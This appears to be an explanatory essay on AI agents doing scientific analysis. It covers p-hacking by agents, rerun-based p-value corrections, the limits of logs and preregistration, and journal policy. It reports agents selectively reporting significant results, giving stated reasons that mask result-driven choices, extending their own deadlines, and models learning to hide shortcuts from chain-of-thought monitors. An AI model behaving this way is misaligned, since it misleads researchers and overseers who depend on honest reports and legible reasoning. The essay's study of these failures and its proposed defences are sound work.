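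In 99 of the submissions to *Into the Unknown*, the program certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and between 8% and 17% of those from each of the other seven agents. It certified 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, although the benchmark's judge had rated Claude's integrity almost as highly as Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge checked only a few headline numbers in each paper, which Claude had reported correctly. They would need more labelled numbers from Claude to be sure.

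A certified number can still be misleading. If an agent runs a hundred analyses and reports only the best one, the program will find that p-value in the right file with the right label and certify it, even though the report leaves out the other 99.

### Running the agent again

To find out whether a result influenced the choice of analysis, it helps to know what the researcher would have reported if the data had come out differently. A human researcher can only guess, because she has already seen the results. An agent can be restarted with no memory of them, as many times as the budget allows.

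In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) turn this into a statistical method. They first show why it is needed, using simulated data from an invented employment programme that had 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6 Luna reported a significant p-value for 98% of the datasets, GPT-6.1 Sol for 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 for 54%. With a single planned test, the figure would have been about 5%.

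The data had nine outcomes, each measured at two dates, which makes 18 simple comparisons. If these were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about 60% of the time. Luna must therefore have searched further, for example among subgroups or different sets of control variables.

The correction starts after an agent has analysed the full data and reported a finding, with its p-value and code. The researchers draw many smaller random samples from the same data and run the agent's code on each, which takes little compute. A sample is favourable if the analysis gives a p-value no larger than the one the agent reported, and unfavourable otherwise.

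The researchers then give fresh copies of the agent the original prompt and samples from both groups, and record how often the copies choose the same analysis. If the agent would have chosen this analysis whatever the data showed, the copies will choose it equally often in both groups. If they choose it more often in the favourable samples, the choice depends on the result.

Let *p* be the reported p-value, *a*₁ the share of favourable samples in which the agent chooses the analysis again, and *a*₀ the share of unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is

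$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_0}$

When *a*₁ and *a*₀ are equal, the correction changes nothing.

### The minimum wage in New Jersey

Gunsilius and colleagues tried the method on data from a famous 1994 economics paper by David Card and Alan Krueger. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. They compared the change in employment in the two states, a design called difference-in-differences. In their main regression, New Jersey's restaurants gained an average of 2.30 full-time-equivalent employees relative to Pennsylvania's (p = 0.055).

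GPT-6 Luna got the same data and an instruction to report the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses that it could justify. It could measure employment in full-time equivalents or by headcount, include or exclude managers, drop or recode restaurants that had left the survey, and choose its control variables. Luna excluded managers, allowed for differences between restaurant chains, and reported a gain of 2.97 employees (p = 0.025).

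The researchers then ran Luna about 3,000 more times on random samples of 150 restaurants. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable samples and 7.2% of the unfavourable ones.

If the higher minimum wage made no difference to employment, this analysis would still give a p-value of 0.0252 or less by chance in about 252 of 10,000 datasets. Luna would choose the analysis in 32 of those 252 and in about 701 of the other 9,748, so it would report the analysis 733 times. The p-value would be this small in 32 of those reports, or 4.3%, which makes the corrected p-value 0.043. Because the number of repeat runs was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so a cautious reader could no longer call the finding significant.

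In the logs from the repeat runs, nearly all the agents looked at the data in the first tenth of their work, and 98% ran some analysis before they wrote any script. Their reported p-values bunch just below 0.05, mainly because they searched over different versions of the regression. They were between 2 and 12.6 times as likely to choose a particular employment measure, or a particular treatment of restaurant chains, when it gave the most significant result. But they also seem to have had a default measure, full-time equivalents without managers, which they still chose 39% of the time when another measure gave a smaller p-value.

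P-curve analysis is designed to detect this bunching, but it needs several p-values, and a reader with only Luna's original report would have had one, 0.025. Reading the analysis closely wouldn't have helped either. The problem was how the agents chose among analyses, and an AI reviewer judged 98.5% of those from the repeat runs to be methodologically sound.

On the same data, GPT-6.1 Sol selected a little more strongly than Luna, with a corrected p-value of 0.053, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed almost no selection. Claude took about 30 looks at the full dataset but didn't choose among them by p-value, explaining that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

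One possible reason is that Claude recognized the data. It mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its logs, and Sol never did. But Claude still showed no significant selection when the researchers disguised the data. The same model reported a significant finding for 74% of the datasets with no real effects, so its good behaviour here may not carry over to other tasks.

### Why counting the tries isn't enough

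Standard corrections for multiple testing require the number of tests, which a trace log can provide. Some agents do the correction themselves. Sol counted 26 analyses for its own minimum-wage finding and applied the Holm method, which is similar to the Bonferroni correction. This raised the finding's p-value from 0.027 to 0.70.

Gunsilius and colleagues argue that a count like this is arbitrary. On the smaller samples, Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194 analyses, so the verdict on a finding could depend on how long that run had searched. The count also leaves out analyses that the agent would have tried if the data had looked different. Across the repeat runs, Sol's reports contained 129 distinct analyses.

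In the simulations with no real effects, the opening of the written report also left out most corrections. Sol and both Claude models corrected the p-values of nearly all their significant findings somewhere, and Luna corrected 58%, but the opening gave the corrected p-value for only 7% to 25% of these findings, depending on the agent. Someone who read only the opening would usually have come away believing a false discovery.

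Repeated runs did much better on the same kind of data: with 640 repeat runs per dataset, the correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. The correction also missed some real effects. When the researchers added a modest true effect on employment, a test planned in advance detected it 79% of the time, while the corrected test was significant only half the time. With a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%.

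Another weakness is that the method works only if the agent returns to its original analysis often enough to measure the difference, which may not happen after a vague prompt. In the employment simulation, Luna returned to it in about 10% of the favourable samples and 0.3% of the unfavourable ones. For 19 of the 99 datasets, it never did, so there was nothing to estimate. The method also assumes that the agent selects in much the same way on a small sample as on the full data.

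Gunsilius and colleagues also assume that the agent implements its analysis correctly, describes it accurately, and judges correctly whether two analyses are the same, an assumption they call "trust your agent". This is a strong assumption, given how often agents' papers don't match their code in *Into the Unknown*. For the minimum-wage data, the researchers had a stronger model check Luna's judgments about which analyses matched, which should make those judgments more reliable.

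### What the records leave out

Logs and result files can be too large to use. The program that traces numbers ran out of time on 15 of the 135 submissions because their result files were so big, and another 16 were too large for the researchers to store. A person can't realistically read files that size, so often only an AI can. But an AI reader may take shortcuts, as Trehan and Chopra's evaluating model did when it read the encouraging summaries and skipped the raw logs.

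A log also covers only the run that produced it. Suppose someone runs an AI scientist system ten times and submits the best paper with its complete log. Every entry in the log is true, but the log omits the other nine runs. The AI Scientist v2 paper reports choosing among whole manuscripts in this way, but the chosen manuscript's log wouldn't have revealed the selection. Rerunning the agent doesn't solve this either. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data, but if she rewrote it after two disappointing attempts, the repeat runs would start from the third version.

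People can also edit a log afterwards. Luo and colleagues edited logs to match the faults they had planted, and an author could edit one to remove evidence of a fault. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor may miss deliberate concealment and faults that were never logged.

Even in a complete, unaltered log, the agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state. Claude Code had reversed its verdicts on the same subject when told to find supporting evidence. Luna's request came from a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted the most compelling finding for a policy brief. Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes. After the first, it wrote that continuing with the others was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but it then chose the outcome with "the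 clearest negative estimate".

In the repeat runs, Luna chose that analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. An auditor who had read only the remark about breadth would have concluded that the results played no part in the choice. (The finding itself survived, with its p-value rising from 0.012 to 0.030.)

Training can make written reasoning a worse guide to what a model does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run whose rewards depended partly on the model's written reasoning. Under such rewards, a model can score higher by not mentioning its shortcuts, and to some extent this model stopped mentioning them. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts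 became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run whose rewards didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

The run was small and not part of any released model, so these percentages don't show how often today's agents keep quiet. The problem extends beyond Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic repeatedly and accidentally put similar pressure on its models' reasoning. (CoT, or "chain of thought", is the model's written reasoning.) It warns that intentional misbehaviour could then look like an honest mistake, and that later models might inherit the habit if they learn from the earlier models' reasoning.

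An admission in a log is still good evidence. When Fable 5 admitted that it was rerunning its training to fish for better results, there was little reason to doubt it. The absence of an admission is harder to interpret. Suppose that a model takes a shortcut in one solution out of five, and an auditor clears every solution whose reasoning doesn't mention one. About 3% of the cleared solutions would contain a shortcut at the rates from the start of Google's run, and about 8% at the rates from the end. Outside auditors may have even less evidence, because OpenAI's models return only summaries of their reasoning.

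## Can hypotheses be fixed before the results are seen?

A log records what an agent did, but it may not show which results the agent would have counted as a failure. If the agent has to state this before it has any results, readers can compare the statement with the paper instead of guessing at the agent's motives. Researchers have used preregistration this way for years in studies on people. AI agents make it easier because they can write a long, detailed plan with almost no effort, but also harder because they can run a whole study in an afternoon, throw it away and register the next one.

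### What the plan has to fix

If an agent is going to run the apple study, "Apples improve wellbeing" is useless as a plan because almost any positive result would fit it. The plan has to name the hypothesis (apples improve mood), the outcome (say, the average evening mood score over seven days) and the analysis, including which students to include, how to handle missing answers and what result would count against the hypothesis. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, the philosopher Mariusz Maziarz (2026) quotes a demanding standard for such plans, which is that they should cover every step, allow only one reading of each, and rule out any other steps.

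The plan also needs a stopping rule. If an analyst runs the test after each of five equal batches of students and stops at the first significant result, a treatment with no effect will appear significant about 14% of the time, not 5%.

Plans for human studies seldom limit the number of attempts, since few people can afford to run a study twenty times. For an agent, the limit may matter more than anything else in the plan. *LoopTitan* (2026), a machine learning project carried out by researchers and agents, limited attempts with a budget of computing hours. A written specification for each study fixed this budget, the models to compare and the criteria for an answer. Before each launch, the team added up the hours already used, including hours from failed runs, and a launch that would exceed the budget needed a researcher's approval. Each run also had a record before it started, so removing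 a disappointing run would leave a gap. Eleven of the 12 studies had predictions on record before the results.

### Who keeps the plan

The simplest way to store a plan is in a file in the agent's own folder, but the agent can rewrite it there. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, warns that an agent with a long plan may change the criteria for success or declare success on incomplete results. The system therefore has a second agent check the plan against the original proposal, and ordinary software hands out the experiments one at a time.

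Agents also shouldn't timestamp their own plans. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes five runs in which a coding agent chose a question, did the study and wrote the paper. In three of them, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. This was harmless, but an agent could make a similar mistake when recording when it wrote a plan.

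People often keep plans in Git, a program that tracks changes to files and dates each one. Git takes the date from the computer that makes the change, so the computer's owner can set it to anything. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) relied on a plan kept in Git, with a stopping rule and criteria for falsification, and acknowledges that this is weaker than registration with an outside body. It also discloses two departures from the plan, including a statistic chosen after the results came out reversed.

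A plan is useful even when the evidence of its date is weak, as long as somebody reads it. Fujimura's agent, which ran on an OpenAI model, had to record each plan before the experiments that used it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then reran the study from its records and checked the plans against the draft. One study tested whether a kind of satellite data helped to match wetlands with similar water patterns. The agent's plan included a control with scrambled data and a rule for qualifying its claim. The scrambled data did about as well as the real data, but the draft's abstract presented the improvement without applying the rule. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established any improvement due to the satellite data. In another run, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results.

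A reader with only the abstract could hardly have caught either problem. Five runs are too few to estimate how often such a reviewer misses one, and the AI models that reviewed the final versions saw only the papers, not the records. But the agents do seem able to separate exploratory from confirmatory research when they have to. The records mark 54 of the 83 claims in the final papers as exploratory. Many agents lack even a usable plan. Lee and colleagues found that nearly all the submissions to *Into the Unknown* lacked adequate records of the required kinds, which included a dated plan.

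Preregistering a plan on a public site such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework (OSF) gives it a date that the author can't alter. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a study of agents' memory, includes two follow-up experiments whose plans the author deposited externally before the first call to a model. The author also published a hash of each plan, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. The paper still labels both experiments post hoc with respect to its main claims, because the author designed them after analysing the main results. The experiments can test a new prediction but can't turn the earlier findings into predictions.

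In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the study takes place. According to the publisher Elsevier's page *Registered Reports*, authors first submit the introduction, hypothesis, methods and proposed analyses, and reviewers can still improve the design. If the journal accepts the plan, it provisionally agrees to publish the study whatever the results, which removes much of the reason to hide a failure. Maziarz finds the evidence for preregistration mixed but thinks registered reports look more effective at getting null results published. *Nature* used to accept them only in the behavioural sciences and cognitive neuroscience but now accepts them in every field it covers, according to Research Information's *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines*.

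Human review suits agents poorly because it takes far longer than the study itself. Fujimura's agents needed between 6.5 and 11.7 working hours to produce a draft. Instead of human review, his system had a second model criticize the agent's top five questions before the main plan, for about $2 a run. The criticism never changed which question the agent chose, but in every run it changed how the agent compared or measured things.

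The strongest commitment is to predict data that nobody has seen, such as next year's stock returns or responses to a survey that hasn't gone out yet. Nobody can fit a hypothesis to results that don't exist. The prediction still has to be recorded in a dated plan, because otherwise the author can wait for the new data and search them for a hypothesis that fits.

### Preregistering for the next model

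New language models come out every couple of weeks, while new data can take years to arrive. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, use these frequent releases to limit p-hacking in studies where a language model does the measuring. For example, a researcher testing a diet might ask a model to read people's food diaries and judge on which of two days they ate less. Rewording the prompt changes some of the answers, so she can keep rewording it until the results suggest that the diet works.

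Under their protocol, a researcher may experiment freely on current models until she settles on a procedure. She then preregisters the exact prompt, the settings, the analysis, the rule for discarding unreadable answers, and a description of eligible future models that is precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies. When the first eligible model comes out, she runs the registered procedure on it as the confirmatory test, since she can't have tuned the prompt to a model that didn't exist yet.

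Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In one, models judged which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written. The public didn't yet have tools that could write such reviews, so the right answer was none. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of consecutive days from a food-logging app. No one had dieted between the two days, so the second should have had fewer calories about half the time.

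They used 20 models from four companies, and 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings). Some prompts were slanted, such as one that hinted at healthier eating on the second day. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration worked on the next model released. The table shows the counts.

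| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Usable combinations of model and configuration | 197 | 184 |
| Successful hacks | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| Hacks that also worked on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |

The protocol would have blocked 17 of 23 hacks (74%) in the first task and 32 of 44 (73%) in the second.

The food-diary result is less impressive than it looks, because many of the 44 hacks may be noise. A model that picked a day at random for each of 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose this low threshold on purpose, and note that a conventional significance test would need 59%. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, and neither did so again on the next model. Noise seldom repeats, and a configuration that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% for all configurations. In the peer-review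 task, however, hacks carried over more often than the general rate, 26% against 12%.

The protocol is meant to remove flukes, so none of this counts against it. But this does suggest that much of the protection comes from allowing only one planned measurement, and less from anything special about a new model.

They also preregistered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, six failed on Grok, though seven is a small sample. The results also show why researchers can't skip preregistration and just wait for a newer model. Five hacks worked on Grok 4.20, including four that had not worked on its predecessor, so a researcher who waited for Grok and then searched would have found something to report.

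The protocol was somewhat less effective against a researcher who tried to game it. When she registered the configuration with the strongest false result, or the one that had worked most often in the past, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. When she used only one company's models, it blocked at least half, though some of those figures rest on very few cases. To check that the protocol doesn't also block true findings, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected these effects about as often as the original model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

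The protocol uses a new measuring instrument on the same data. If the 100 people in a sample happened to eat less on the second day, every good model would find that drop, even if the researcher had gone through many other samples first. A new model that reanalysed the New Jersey restaurant survey would also find the same chance patterns. The protocol suits studies in which a language model labels text, but it does little for a hypothesis that somebody drew from the numbers.

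### Agents as subjects

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) is about a different kind of study, in which a person runs the experiment and AI agents are the subjects. Researchers give the agents economic games or moral dilemmas to learn how the agents behave, or to learn something about people.

To show how much the set-up matters, Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. She varied the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check.

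Researchers who use her preregistration template state the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt and the rule for handling refusals. If they plan to test several models, they must list and report them all. They also state how many prompts they tried in pilot work, on which models, and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. This pilot history would be at least as useful for papers that agents write, and an agent's log could supply most of it.

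Vaccaro argues that preregistration matters more for cheap experiments, because the expense of human studies helped keep researchers from searching through hundreds of versions. She is replying to the economist John Horton and colleagues, who think preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. She's right, and her argument applies even more strongly when the researcher is a program. She also points out that publishing the code lets others repeat the final version of an experiment but doesn't reveal the earlier ones.

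### Ways around a preregistration

An agent could register twenty plans and publish the one that worked. Even if all twenty ideas were false, there is a 64% chance that at least one would appear to work, and the resulting paper would have a genuine preregistration. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes every registration public after a time. These are decent defences against people, but an agent can word the same plan in twenty different ways, and someone would have to look for the other nineteen registrations.

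A better defence is to register the whole series of runs instead of a single study. Fujimura promised in advance to report every run he started and not to exclude or repeat any after seeing its result. He registered five runs, not counting his pilot, but after seeing the results of three, he decided to count the pilot and skip the last run. He reports this as a deviation, and it's hard to see what he gained by it. Readers can judge that only because his original plan is on record.

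It's also possible to look at the data first and register afterwards. Vaccaro's template has researchers attest that they haven't begun collecting data, but she admits that this can't stop someone from lying. A data owner could prevent early looks by releasing the data only after the plan is dated. Agents have an advantage over people here because an operator can start one in an empty folder, have it write the plan, and only then give it the data, with a log recording the order. But the operator might still have run another agent on the same data earlier and put its findings in the prompt.

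An agent analyzing public data may have been trained on papers that already report the results. It can then "predict" a finding from those papers before it starts the analysis. It may do this without dishonesty and without being able to tell where the idea came from. By the standard that Rubin borrowed from Worrall, such data can't test the hypothesis, because they helped to produce it.

By the earlier arithmetic, one significant result from a fair test raises the probability that an idea is true from 10% to 64%. Suppose an agent has learned of that result from a published paper, preregisters it as a prediction, and confirms it on the same data. The confirmation adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 64%. A reader who takes it for a second, independent test will put the probability at about 97%.

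The best remedy is to use data from after the model's training ended. Failing that, a researcher can disguise the dataset, as Gunsilius and colleagues did with the minimum-wage survey, or invent the task, as Luo and colleagues did. She could also question the model about the dataset beforehand, though a model that can't recall a paper may still have learned from it. Waiting for a newer model doesn't help, since it will probably have been trained on more text.

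Maziarz objects that researchers can choose predictions that are likely to succeed, a practice the paper calls "pre-hacking". Without breaking any rule, a drug company can preregister a trial that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit, or one that compares its drug with a sugar pill when a placebo that mimicked the side effects would have made the drug look worse. Maziarz is mainly worried about the effect on whole fields. Journals reward novelty, and results often depend on small design choices, so different teams will register different designs in the hope of contradicting one another. The field then ends up with many careful, preregistered studies that disagree.

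Agents could efficiently simulate a hundred designs and register the most promising one. A milder version of this may already happen unintentionally. Fujimura's agents ran short feasibility probes before writing their main plans, under instructions to favour questions with unpredictable answers. Yet in 19 of 20 reviews of the final papers, AI reviewers judged the main answer partly predictable from the design.

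Preregistration doesn't prevent pre-hacking, and Maziarz is right that it doesn't change the incentives. But a pre-hacked paper at least correctly reports that the hypothesis came before the results, and it lets readers examine the design. They should ask how likely the prediction was to come true even if the hypothesis was false. If a design succeeds 80% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 60% of the time when it's false, success raises the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to only about 13%. When designs conflict, Maziarz suggests analysing the data in all the reasonable ways and reporting the full range of results. That used to be laborious, but agents make it easy. Vaccaro notes that researchers can also preregister the full range of analyses.

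Leaving planned hypotheses out of the paper may do more damage than any of these problems. Maziarz cites a study in which the reports of about half of preregistered psychology experiments left out some of the hypotheses in their plans. A plan does very little if nobody compares it with the paper, and AI reviewers can make that comparison.

### Trying to break the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, instead want agents to spend their time trying to refute a claim before anyone writes it up. They would treat a result as incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to prove it wrong. Scientists have always known they should do this, but it took time they could spend on the next paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can produce a refutation just as easily.

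To show the need, they gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other for evidence of no relationship. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first agent found that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no relationship (p = 0.855).

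These findings conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. The second agent gave its estimate per nanomole. In the first agent's units, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent chose a less precise analysis, so its result can't rule out the effect the first agent reported. The two papers would still have reported opposite main findings, and the demonstration shows how easily an agent can get "no effect" by using an imprecise analysis.

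Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system by Kexin Huang and colleagues, as proof that agents can do this kind of testing. It derives the implications of a hypothesis, tests them one after another, and combines the results using e-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. The agent multiplies the e-values from successive tests, and if there is no effect, the product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The agent can therefore stop at any point without raising the false positive rate above 5%, so it doesn't need to set a stopping rule in advance. The guarantee fails if the agent leaves some of the tests out of the product.

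This approach doesn't depend on when anyone thought of the hypothesis. A claim that has survived twenty serious attempts to break it is worth believing even if the author thought of it after seeing the results. But an agent trying to get its paper accepted can pick refutations that were never going to succeed and report that the claim survived, which is pre-hacking again. It makes more sense to have a different agent test the claim, as happened among Maier's 936 agents, where scripts based on referees' major criticisms overturned about half of the conclusions they tested. Adversarial testing also needs some preregistration of its own, such as a dated list of the planned attacks.

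Fixing a hypothesis in advance also can't correct flaws in the data. POPPER reanalyses existing databases, and if a survey is biased, every test on it may share the bias. Fa and Culjak accept this and conclude that what agents produce in the empirical sciences should count as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

### What journals, conferences and funders ask for

The rules of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern disclosure. ICMJE (2026), the committee of medical editors whose recommendations many journals follow, added a section on AI in January and revised its guidance on registering clinical trials. According to the website Journal Metrics, authors must now describe AI-run analysis in the methods section and AI help with writing in the acknowledgments. The apple researcher could comply by acknowledging that a chatbot polished her introduction, without telling readers that it had also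 supplied the hypothesis.

Under *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of PJOHNS, a Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat surgery, authors should provide the full prompt behind any AI-generated results, along with the date, the tool and its version. If Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had been writing for this journal, readers would have seen the instruction to select the results closest to the hypothesis. But Yin, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that some medical journals' guidelines didn't specify whether authors could use AI to analyse data.

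In its *2025 Policy on the Use of Large Language Models* (2025), NeurIPS asked authors to describe a language model in the experimental setup if it was an important part of the method. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI venues did not require preregistration, although NeurIPS had hosted small workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. The Agents4Science page *Paper Submissions* lists how much of each paper's hypothesis development AI did, from under 5% to over 95%, and the result of an agent's audit of the code.

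Fa and Culjak want journals to require a runnable copy of every analysis and to encourage reviewers to examine it with an agent. But NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) ban reviewers in that track from using any language model or agent, though the main conference was running an experiment with approved AI help.

Under disclosure rules of this kind, readers learn that an AI did the analysis, but they would also need a log to know how many analyses it ran and a plan written in advance to know what results it predicted. Vaccaro proposes that conferences and journals encourage or require preregistration for experiments on agents, and that funders consider making it a condition of their grants.

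Medicine shows that a rule like this can work if the right people impose it. In 2004, the ICMJE announced that its members' journals would no longer publish unregistered trials, and LIMSWiki's *Clinical trials registry* calls this probably the most important motive for registering trials. But according to Maziarz, the main American registry at first did not ask about a trial's primary outcome or its analysis, so a company could register a trial properly and still decide afterwards what it had been testing.
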